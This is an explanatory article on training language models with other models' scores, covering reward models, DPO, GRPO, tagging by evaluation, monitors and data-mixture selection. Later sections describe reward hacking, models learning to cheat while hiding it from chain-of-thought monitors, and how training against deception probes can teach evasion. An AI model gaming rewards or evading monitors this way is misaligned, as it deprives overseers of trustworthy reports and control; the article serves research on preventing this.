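# Training a Larger Model on Other Models' Evaluations

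## How one model's scores can train another

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how likely each next token is. Models first learn to predict large amounts of existing text, and developers then train them further using judgments of the quality of what they write. Many of these judgments now come from other models. A *target model* writes answers, an *evaluator* gives each answer a *score* (a number, a label or a ranking), and training changes the target's weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

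Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the loop in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards instead of worked examples. The target model, called the *policy*, writes a response to a prompt, and the evaluator scores it. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's weights slightly, and the cycle repeats with new responses from the updated policy, often for thousands of batches.

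*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which one model's scores trained another. The largest model trained was Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, and some of the prompts came from HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Each prompt had a rubric, a list of criteria worth positive or negative points. A second model, such as Google's Gemma 4 26B, read each answer and marked every criterion as met or not met. The reward was the sum of the points for the met criteria, divided by the total of the positive points. With criteria worth +5, +3 and −4, an answer that met the +5 and the −4 would earn (5 − 4) / 8 = 0.125.

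### Why a model does the scoring

Most tasks come without a score. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, note that rules can check answers in mathematics and coding, but that elsewhere developers have to construct a reward from data. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, called it "prohibitively expensive" to have people supply the reward directly for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so they trained a second network to predict human choices and used it to reward the agent. Contractors compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, took three to five seconds per comparison, and gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

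People take much longer to judge a language model's answer than a two-second clip. Plesner and colleagues found that Gemma 4 26B takes about half a second on one H100 (an Nvidia data-centre chip) to judge an answer, or roughly 14 chip-hours for 96,000 answers. A person who needed five minutes per answer, probably a low guess for medical advice, would take 8,000 hours, or about four working years. Most readers can't judge some outputs at all. A code change across hundreds of files is too long to read carefully, and only a few specialists can check a new proof.

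Human labels are noisy too. For OpenAI's InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors compared responses to fairly ordinary customer prompts, and any two of them agreed about 73% of the time. The publisher Manning gives a rule of thumb in a chapter summary that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while preference data from models has low noise and high bias. This difference matters for training because averaging over many labels removes noise but leaves bias intact, and the policy then trains towards the bias. Lambert still sees a need for people to handle tasks at the edge of what models can do and to establish which answers are right.

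The evaluator is often smaller than the model it scores, takes less compute to run, or is worse at the task. *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023), a survey, describes the learned evaluator as usually smaller than the model under training. The InstructGPT team used evaluators with 6 billion weights even for a model with 175 billion, because this saved a lot of compute and evaluators with 175 billion weights could be unstable to train. More generally, the evaluator has to read every response the model being trained writes, so a smaller evaluator saves compute each time. A weaker evaluator may still be useful because recognising a good answer can be easier than producing one. And a developer training the strongest model available has no stronger one to grade it with.

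Plesner and colleagues put the cost of grading 1,000 tasks at $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model from Anthropic, and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B. Opus graded one criterion per call and Gemma up to three, but most of the difference comes from the price per token. Policies trained on Gemma's grades scored on average 0.01 below the best result from any grader in the comparison, on a scale with a maximum of 1. That result is somewhat too favorable to Gemma, since the researchers picked it after seeing the results. They also never trained a policy on Opus's grades, so it is unknown whether those would have produced better policies.

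Even a cheap grader can be stronger than the target. The targets in these experiments had between 1.7 and 8 billion weights, and almost all the graders were larger. The exception was Qwen3 8B, and policies trained on its grades did worse than their untrained baseline, even though its verdicts matched those of frontier models about as well as Gemma 4 26B's did. The cause is unknown, so this is weak evidence about small graders in general, but it is a reason not to assume from the Gemma result that they will work. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that mid-sized models often struggle with complex grading instructions. Its remedy is to have several frontier models grade sample answers, take the median grade on each criterion, and train the grader to reproduce those medians before its grades are used for training.

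### Learning a score from comparisons

A *reward model* is an evaluator that learns to score from comparisons. Someone looks at two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model, usually a language model with a final layer that outputs a single number $r$, scores both, and training minimises

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

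The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so $\sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ can serve as the predicted probability that the person would choose the preferred response. If the two scores are equal, the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2, the prediction is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13, and the gradient pushes the two scores towards the right order.

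The formula uses only the difference between two scores. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a reward of 3.2 has no meaning on its own. The InstructGPT team had to choose a zero point, so it shifted the scores to make answers written by its contractors average 0. To get more comparisons from each labelling session, the team asked contractors to rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming in their version of the formula that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice.

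### Pushing the target towards higher scores

The *policy gradient* turns a score into a change in weights. In its simplest form,

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; (r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights to make $y$ more likely. The score $r$, minus a baseline $b$, sets how far to move them and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. A common baseline is the average score for the same prompt. Suppose that four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. The average is 0.45, so the last response gets a weight of +0.35, the first gets −0.25, and the two in the middle get −0.05 each. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that this is the same gradient as in ordinary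 training on text, except that the reward weights each response. The text in this case is the policy's own responses. The formula uses only the evaluator's score for each response, regardless of how the evaluator arrived at it.

Developers often add a brake. They keep a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and make the policy pay for moving away from it:

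$$\text{maximise} \;\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from the copy's. It is 0 when the two are identical, and about 2.3 when the policy's typical responses have become ten times likelier than they were at the start. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily each unit is penalized. According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), this *KL penalty* stops the policy from settling too early on a single way of answering and keeps the responses close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable.

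Lambert observes that many developers now switch off the penalty when they train models to reason on problems with checkable answers, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo as recent models trained without it. Plesner and colleagues also trained without an effective penalty, although their rewards came from fallible graders.

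### Measuring an alarm

Some evaluators look for misbehaviour instead of grading quality. Such a *monitor* usually gives each transcript a suspicion score and raises an alarm above some threshold. Two rates describe how well the alarm works:

$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{\text{bad transcripts flagged}}{\text{all bad transcripts}}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{good transcripts flagged}}{\text{all good transcripts}}.$$

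If 50 of 1,000 transcripts contain misbehaviour, a monitor that flags 40 of those 50 and 95 of the 950 harmless ones has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. Even with those rates, only 40 of its 135 alarms are correct. If each alarm reduces the policy's reward, most of the penalties will be for good behaviour.

Lowering the threshold raises both rates. To describe a monitor without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold and take the area under the curve, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals a simple probability:

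$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{bad}} > s_{\text{good}}),$$

where $s_{\text{bad}}$ and $s_{\text{good}}$ are the suspicion scores of one randomly chosen bad transcript and one good one, and a tie counts as half. A coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. Like the reward model's loss, AUROC ignores a constant shift, and that can hide a practical failure. Suppose that training teaches the policy a blander tone and every suspicion score drops by 0.2. The AUROC stays the same, because the order has not changed, but an alarm set at 0.5 now misses everything that used to score between 0.5 and 0.7.

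### Proxies, gold measures and checks

A reward model's score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the quality that developers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as $r^{\star} - \tilde{r}$, where $r^{\star}$ is the true objective and $\tilde{r}$ is the proxy. The paper also counts the proxy as faulty wherever it ranks two responses in a different order from the true objective. This second criterion is probably more useful, because learned scores have no natural zero. Training tends to make a policy produce more of the misranked responses if the proxy scores them highly.

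In one variant of their experiment with the video game Pong, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training and did not update the reward model after that. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. It earned a high learned reward but did badly on the game's own score. Collecting new comparisons throughout training helped prevent this.

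In Pong the true score was available for comparison. For most language tasks nobody can observe $r^{\star}$, so experimenters use a *gold measure*, a second evaluator that they trust more than the proxy. Plesner and colleagues had three frontier models from different companies grade the finished policies. Two human experts checked 50 of Opus's verdicts and found no errors, but a true error rate of 6% would still produce no errors in a sample of 50 about one time in twenty. The three models may also share biases.

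The same kind of score can be used to train a model, by updating its weights, or only to check it. Some checks are more separate from training than others. In *Rubricon* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics automatically, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite graded a 9-billion-weight policy both during training and in the final evaluation. The evaluation used 500 fresh prompts and rubrics written by experts, so it could expose a bad training rubric but not a weakness in Flash-Lite's grading, which would inflate both sets of scores. Using scores to choose among trained models is a borderline case. The InstructGPT team chose among versions of one of its models by their reward-model scores on validation prompts, so those scores affected which weights the team kept, even though they weren't used to update them.

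### A short history

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues successfully used learned rewards to train agents for Atari games and simulated robots, and in 2022 InstructGPT applied the method to a general-purpose language model. Later that year Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced part of the human labelling with a model's judgements against written principles. In 2023 OpenAI researchers trained strong models on the labels of weaker ones to simulate people supervising systems more capable than themselves. According to Lambert, models became able to judge text dependably with the GPT-4 generation, which arrived that same year. Since 2025 developers have increasingly given such judges rubrics and used their grades as rewards in fields like medicine, law and finance, where no program can check the answer.

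Every method of training one model on another's scores raises two questions. What information must a score contain for a model to learn from it? And how long can a model train to raise its score before the score stops reflecting the quality it used to measure?

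## From a score to a change in the larger model

Suppose that a target model writes four responses to the same prompt, and an evaluator scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. A developer can turn those numbers into a weight update in several ways. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, points out that the common ones share a formula, which in simplified form is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_i c_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

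This is the policy gradient again, except that a coefficient $c_i$, which depends on the training method, replaces the score minus the baseline. If it is 1 for every response, this is ordinary fine-tuning on text. A coefficient of 0 ignores a response, and a negative one makes it less likely. For the four responses, the coefficients are:

| Route | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter at 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
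| Best of four | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference pair (first step, β = 0.1) | +0.05 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Reinforcement learning, group-normalised | +1.22 | +0.17 | +0.17 | −1.57 |
| Tagging each response with its evaluation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only comparisons within a row mean anything, since the learning rate sets the overall size of the step.

### Filtering and best-of-n

A filter at 0.5 keeps three responses, and the target trains on them equally. The 0.1 response has no effect, and neither does the gap between 0.9 and 0.6. Developers can filter text from any source this way, including the documents for a model's first training. When the target writes the responses itself, a fixed threshold also shifts the training data towards easy prompts. If the target passes an easy prompt 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, four attempts at each leave on average 3.6 responses to the easy prompt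 and 0.4 to the hard one. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) attributes this imbalance to giving every prompt the same number of attempts.

Best-of-n fine-tuning keeps only the highest-scoring response to each prompt, here the one that scored 0.9. Even a prompt whose best response scored 0.1 contributes that response, unless the developer adds a threshold.

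KL divergence roughly measures how strongly each method selects. If the target learned to reproduce the kept responses exactly, a filter that keeps three quarters of all responses would move it by log(4/3), or 0.29. Best-of-n would move it by about log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.2 for n = 64. Going from n = 4 to n = 64 therefore makes selection about five times as strong but takes sixteen times as many responses and evaluations. Developers can also repeat a mild selection on the updated model to accumulate the effect.

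Training only on correct responses works surprisingly well in mathematics. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems whose final answers a program could check, with four responses per problem. Repeated rounds of fine-tuning on the correct responses raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 23.6% to 52.3%. Accuracy reached 56.1% with two refinements, one that corrects for how much the policy has changed since it generated a response and one that limits the size of each update. The reinforcement learning method from *DeepSeekMath*, which also learns from wrong answers, reached 56.3%, but a gap of 0.2 points is too small to show which method is better.

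The winners-only model learned faster at first, but its responses quickly lost variety. Its progress slowed after about 100 iterations, and the model trained with reinforcement learning overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the loss of variety, because a model that keeps writing similar solutions gives the evaluator little to choose between. An experiment with a smaller Llama model gives some support for this. When they loosened the cap on upward updates, its responses stayed more varied and it did better late in training.

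It also matters which version of the target writes the responses. *DeepSeekMath* reports that, for a model with 1.3 billion weights, filtering responses from the original model worked about as well early in training as filtering new ones from the current model. Later, when the current model differed more from the original, filtering new responses worked clearly better.

### Preference pairs and DPO

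A preference pair takes the 0.9 response as preferred and the 0.1 response as rejected, and ignores the two in the middle. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on such pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, *DPO*, starts from the objective with the KL penalty in the previous section. That objective has an exact solution:

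$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \,/\, Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the four responses were the only possible ones and each began at 25%, $\beta = 1$ would move them to about 34%, 25%, 25% and 15%. With $\beta = 0.1$ the top response would get 91% and the bottom one 0.03%, so $\beta$ controls how hard this kind of training selects.

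Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by solving for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the $Z$ term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives

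$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{+} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{+} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{-} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{-} \mid x)}\right),$$

with $y_{+}$ for the preferred response and $y_{-}$ for the rejected one. The policy now plays the part of the reward model, and its implied reward for a response is $\beta$ times the log of how much likelier that response has become.

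At the start the policy equals the reference copy, so both logs are 0. The gradient raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. Its coefficient is $\beta$ times the probability that the policy currently gives to the wrong order, which at the start is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The coefficient shrinks as the policy gets the order right. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. For the policy to predict the preference with 88% confidence at $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one has to grow by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Spread over 200 tokens, that is only about 10% per token.

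DPO discards the size of the gap between the two scores. A pair that scored 0.61 and 0.60 gives the same loss as one that scored 0.9 and 0.1, even if the evaluator could easily have ranked the close pair the other way. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. In the original recipe, the responses come from the starting model, so the evaluator never scores what the policy writes later. Developers can repeat the procedure with fresh responses, as Xiong and colleagues did. Their repeated version reached 48.8%, the lowest result among the methods they trained on the Qwen model. They don't establish why, but noisy labels are an unlikely cause because the pairs came from a program that checked answers.

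### Reinforcement learning on group-normalised scores

Reinforcement learning can use all four responses. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the method that DeepSeek introduced, gives each response an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}.$$

The four scores have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.287, so the first response gets an advantage of (0.9 − 0.55)/0.287 = +1.22, the middle two get +0.17 each, and the last gets −1.57. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, even those in a good paragraph of a bad answer. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict the expected score and uses the prediction as the baseline. This network is typically about as large as the policy, and using the group average as the baseline makes it unnecessary.

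Lambert notes that the advantage depends only on how a response compares with the others to the same prompt. GRPO therefore keeps the scores' order and relative spacing but discards their level and scale. Scores of 0.509, 0.506, 0.506 and 0.501 produce the same advantages as the original four. If differences that small are noise in the evaluator, the policy trains on them as strongly as it would on real differences. If all four scores are equal, every advantage is 0 and the prompt has no effect. Selection also has no built-in limit, since each cycle draws new responses from the updated policy. It continues until the developer stops the run or a KL penalty balances the reward.

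*DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO did better than fine-tuning on fresh correct responses, and credits GRPO's ability to reward and penalise by degree. But the comparison doesn't show how much the extra information in the scores helped, because the methods differed in several ways. GRPO used graded scores from a reward model and made bad responses less likely, while the fine-tuning used a correctness check and ignored bad responses.

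Xiong and colleagues tried to separate these factors on Llama 3.2 3B, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Plain policy gradient training did badly on prompts where all four answers were wrong, probably because it makes all four less likely without indicating what to write instead. Dropping those prompts gave the largest improvement, and dividing by the standard deviation added little. They conclude that GRPO works well mainly because it ignores such prompts. This can't be the whole explanation, because subtracting the mean also gives those prompts a coefficient of 0, and doing that alone did not raise the reward. Their checker gave only two values, so the experiment can't show whether the difference between a 0.9 and a 0.6 is worth keeping.

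### Tagging text with its evaluation

A developer can also put the evaluation into the prompt. The target then trains on all four responses, each after a tag that describes its evaluation, and at deployment the developer supplies the tag for the standard they want. The simplest tag would be the score itself, but Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, describe the evaluator instead. At deployment, they describe a better evaluator than any they used in training. They hope the model has learned to meet whatever standard the tag describes, even one that nobody could apply. In the fine-tuning version, training keeps every response, so all the selection comes from the choice of tag. This works only if the model generalises to a tag it has never seen.

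In their first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote responses with one of four political slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and Llama 3.1 8B was trained on them. One version was trained with tags giving the correct slant, a second without tags, and a third with randomly shuffled tags. At test time the tag described an unbiased evaluator, which had not appeared in training. Another Claude model, Haiku 4.5, judged 64.8% of the paired answers from the model trained with correct tags to be even-handed, against 49.8% without tags and 49.4% with shuffled ones.

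The original Llama model, before any of this training, scored 82.0%, though it also refused more often. Tagging recovered less than half of the even-handedness lost by training on the slanted data. A reader raised this about an earlier version of the experiment in *Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training*, a post by the same team. The team agreed that it was technically true of that experiment, but replied that a developer may have only biased data for a task and still need to train on it. The same reader asked whether "unbiased" was a stronger standard than those in training or just a point between progressive and conservative. Neither version of the experiment shows which is true.

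The second experiment used reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B was shown a one-digit addition and a user's answer, which was wrong about half the time, and had to judge whether the answer was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1. Endorsing it earned $s$, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5 and represented how strongly the evaluator favored agreement. The tag gave $s$ as a "suggestibility level" between 33% and 100%, and was set to 0% at test time. Tagged models endorsed a wrong answer in 21.6% of responses on average, compared with 47.9% for untagged ones. Results varied widely between runs. Six of the nine tagged runs learned to follow the tag, while the other three kept agreeing much as the original model did.

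The reward explains part of this result. Since $s$ averages 1, a model that isn't shown $s$ earns the same on average for endorsing a wrong answer as for rejecting it, so the reward doesn't discourage endorsing wrong answers. When the model is shown $s$, it earns the most by rejecting wrong answers whenever the tag is below 67%. Honesty therefore earned the most reward on about half of the training prompts, and the 0% tag extended a pattern that training had rewarded. Training on those prompts alone might have worked as well, but Harris and colleagues did not test that. They also used a test at $s = 0.25$, inside the range they had held out, to choose among saved versions of the model.

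A related method, *inoculation prompting*, adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompt, so that the model associates the behaviour with the request. The developer must know in advance what the bad behaviour will be, whereas tagging requires only a description of the evaluator. Nobody has compared the two methods directly. Tagging has two further weaknesses. The model may treat a description of an impossibly good evaluator as implausible and rely instead on what it learned about real ones. It also adapts to weak evaluators, so in the arithmetic experiment, false agreement rose as the tag described a more suggestible evaluator.

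### Direct and indirect pressure

In all of these methods the evaluator supplies a number, an order or a description. If the evaluator is a neural network, a developer could also use calculus to find the direction in which each of its inputs would have to move to improve the score, and training could pass that direction back into the target's weights. This is called *differentiating through the evaluator*. It doesn't work directly when the evaluator reads text, because tokens are discrete and a word can't move slightly towards a better one. Rafailov and colleagues give this as the reason developers normally use reinforcement learning here. The problem doesn't arise with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the target's activations, which are the numbers that pass between its layers.

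Let $R(y,\theta)$ be a reward that may depend on both the response and the activations behind it. The expected reward is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y,\theta)$. The product rule, together with $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[R(y,\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{which responses become likelier}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta R(y,\theta)\big]}_{\text{same response, different activations}}.$$

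Suppose the reward includes a penalty whenever a probe detects deception. The second term of the gradient would then teach the model to produce the same deceptive text with activations that the probe misses. Standard policy gradient methods leave that term out. They treat the evaluator's score as a fixed number and use it only to weight the response. If the evaluator reads only text, the term is zero anyway, because, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, only the policy's probabilities in the usual objective depend on the weights being trained. If the evaluator is a probe on the model being trained, leaving the term out matters. Taufeeque and colleagues give this argument in an appendix to *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a paper about training against deception probes.

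The argument rules out one way of fooling a probe but not others. Suppose a model writes two cheating solutions to a coding task. One has a blunt comment and gets a suspicion score of 0.9, and the other presents the cheat as sensible engineering and gets 0.3. No gradient passes through the probe, but the second solution loses less reward, so training makes it more likely. This pressure is indirect because it can only favour evasions that the model happens to write, but over thousands of batches it may be enough to teach the model to evade the probe. OpenAI researchers penalised a model when a monitor detected signs of cheating in its written reasoning, and the model learned to cheat without revealing it there, although no gradient passed through that monitor either.

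Activations can also change as a side effect, because the same weights produce both the activations and the text. Indirect pressure is probably most dangerous on tasks where honest responses rarely earn a high reward, since most high-scoring responses will then be evasive. Filters, best-of-n and preference pairs carry the same risk, because a response that fools the evaluator passes the filter or wins the comparison.

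### What to do with a flagged response

Suppose the response that scored 0.9 had cheated and a monitor caught it. The usual penalty is to set its score to 0, which changes the four advantages to −1.17, +0.99, +0.99 and −0.81. If the developer instead discards the response, its coefficient is 0 and the other three have advantages of +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. If the monitor had missed the cheat, the response's advantage would have been +1.22. Escaping detection therefore raises its coefficient by 2.39 under the penalty and by 1.22 under discarding, so discarding roughly halves the incentive to evade the monitor.

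The forum post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists discarding as one of several responses softer than a penalty. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The post leaves open how discarding compares with a penalty and cites no experiment on the question. It also cites no test of a variant in which the model itself is asked whether it misbehaved.

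Evidence on a different kind of filtering is discouraging. A developer can train one model without safeguards, remove the cheating responses from its output, and train a second model on the rest. According to the post, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the second model still cheated and was still misaligned. The post suggests that traits may pass from one model to another through text that shows no sign of them, which filtering out visible cheating would not prevent.

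Fixing the environment is more attractive when possible. If a model passes a coding task by hard-coding the answers to visible tests, the developer can add hidden ones. Hard-coding then no longer earns reward, whether or not a monitor notices it, so the reward doesn't have to include the monitor's verdict. Someone still has to find the flaw, though, and a model may find the next one first. The post reports no experiment comparing this approach with a penalty.

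In the most ambitious proposal, a judge describes the misbehaviour at several levels of generality, and the developer derives a rule from the descriptions. The model writes responses with the rule in its prompt and is then trained on those responses with the rule removed from the prompt, so that it learns to follow the rule by default. A general rule might also cover versions of the misbehaviour that the monitor would miss. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure, and the post quotes a doubt about its basis from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Models learn from human writing that text following a promise to be honest tends to be honest. The further later training moves the weights from that starting point, the less reason there is to expect the promise to work. The post's author guesses that regular retraining on such rules could limit this drift.

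## Small models that choose a larger model's training data

An evaluator can influence a model before the model generates any text. During pretraining, a model learns to predict existing text, and its developers have to choose which text to use and in what proportions. Testing each choice on a full-sized model would require an expensive training run, so developers often use a small model instead. They measure its loss on the candidate text, or train it on samples of that text, and use the losses to decide what the large model will train on. The small model never evaluates the large model's output, so the coefficient $c_i$ in the previous section's formula now applies to a document instead of a response.

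### Excess loss

The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a loss of 3.0 corresponds to a probability of about 5%. Text with a high loss looks like the obvious choice, since the model predicts it badly. But no model can predict some text, such as an arbitrary surname, and training on it teaches very little. *Excess loss* corrects for this by subtracting the loss of a *reference model*, which has already trained on similar text:

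$$\text{excess loss} = \ell_{\text{current}} - \ell_{\text{reference}}.$$

| Token | Current loss | Reference loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary surname (noise) | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| A key term in a textbook definition (learnable) | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| "of" in "United States of America" (already learned) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The surname has the highest raw loss, but the textbook term has twenty times the excess loss of either other token, because the reference model has learned the term and the current model hasn't yet.

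Some evidence suggests that raw loss is a poor guide for choosing training data. In *OPUS*, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models on the highest-loss sequences from FineWeb, a large web corpus. In all four combinations of model size and optimiser, these models scored 0.3 to 0.7 points below models trained on random sequences. On the best-rated part of FineWeb-Edu, a more heavily filtered corpus, the same method roughly matched random selection, which fits the idea that noise caused the lower scores on FineWeb.

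With a small reference model, though, this correction may undervalue the hardest useful text. If the small model can't predict a long proof well, its loss on the proof will be high too, and the excess loss will be close to zero even if the large model could learn a lot from the proof.

### Setting the mixture before training

Xie and colleagues (2023) applied excess loss to whole domains in *DoReMi*. Their main dataset was the Pile, a public collection of 22 sources that include web pages, code and scientific papers. They began by training a small reference model on a default mixture. Then they trained another small model, which researchers call a *proxy model* because it stands in for the large one, and adjusted the weight $w_d$ of each domain $d$ as it trained:

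$$w_d \;\leftarrow\; \frac{w_d\, e^{\eta\, x_d}}{\sum_k w_k\, e^{\eta\, x_k}}.$$

Here $x_d$ is the proxy model's average excess loss in the domain, with negative token values counted as zero, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. If two domains start at 50% each and have excess losses of 0.5 and 0.1, then with $\eta = 1$ their weights become about 60% and 40%. The proxy model trains with these weights, so it improves faster in the first domain, and that domain's excess loss should then shrink. Adding a small uniform share keeps every domain's weight above zero. Xie and colleagues then averaged the weights over the run, set both small models aside, and sampled the large model's training data in those proportions.

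A proxy model with 280 million parameters set the training mixture for a model with 8 billion, about 30 times larger. The large model's average accuracy on downstream tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the Pile's default weights, and it reached the default model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. The large model's predictions improved in every domain, even those whose share of the data had fallen. This is impressive for such a small proxy, but people had set the default weights by hand, and the result shows only that those weights were poor, not that excess loss finds the best mixture.

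In *RegMix*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained 512 tiny models, with 1 million weights each, on different random mixtures, without using a reference model. They fitted a regression that predicts validation loss from the mixture and used it to search many untried mixtures. They then trained a model with 1 billion weights on the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. This model did best among 64 models of that size trained on other mixtures. The paper reports results that match or exceed DoReMi's with about 10% of the compute.

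A search like this can go wrong if the best mixture for the small models is not the best for the large one. Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*, ran RegMix with proxy models of 70 million weights and a target of 12 billion. As they enlarged the search, the chosen mixture became better for the small model, but results on the large one rose and fell. This looks like a mild case of overoptimisation, in which a score keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving. RegMix still reduced the number of tokens the large model needed to reach a set level on several skills, by 40.1% across three runs, or by 23.8% once they counted the search itself.

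### When small runs rank data differently

DoReMi and RegMix both assume that what helps a small model will help a large one. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 23 data recipes that differed in their mix of sources, quality filter, removal of duplicates and underlying corpus. Their models came from three families and had 70 million to 1 billion weights.

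Researchers usually train the small model on every data recipe with identical settings and recommend the winner. This can select the wrong recipe, because the team that trains the large model then tunes the settings to the recipe it was given, and the best recipe at one fixed setting may not be the best after tuning.

The learning rate had the most effect on how the datasets ranked, while batch size and weight decay had less. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 125 million weights on DCLM, a public web corpus, and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. At the lower of two ordinary learning rates, the original DCLM gave a lower validation loss and a higher average on five benchmarks. At a slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better on both.

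A single training step shows how this can happen. The change in validation loss is approximately

$$\Delta\ell \approx -\eta\, a + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, b,$$

where $\eta$ is now the learning rate, $a$ measures how well the training gradient lines up with the validation gradient, and $b$ measures how sharply the validation loss curves along that step. Suppose that recipe A has $a = 1.0$ and $b = 8$, and recipe B has $a = 0.8$ and $b = 2$. With $\eta = 0.01$, A lowers the loss by 0.0096 and B by 0.0079, so A looks better. With $\eta = 0.1$, A lowers it by 0.06 and B by 0.07, and the order flips.

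Their remedy is to train the small model at a learning rate so low that the first term dominates. The paper gives both $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$ for its main comparison, where $3 \times 10^{-4}$ would be standard. At the low rate, the small GPT-2's ranking of the 23 recipes had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from a Pythia model with 1 billion weights, tuned separately for each recipe. (A correlation of 1 would mean an identical order.) At the standard rate, many recipes changed rank substantially. The researchers also prove that the method preserves the order for wide enough random-feature models, a simplified kind of network.

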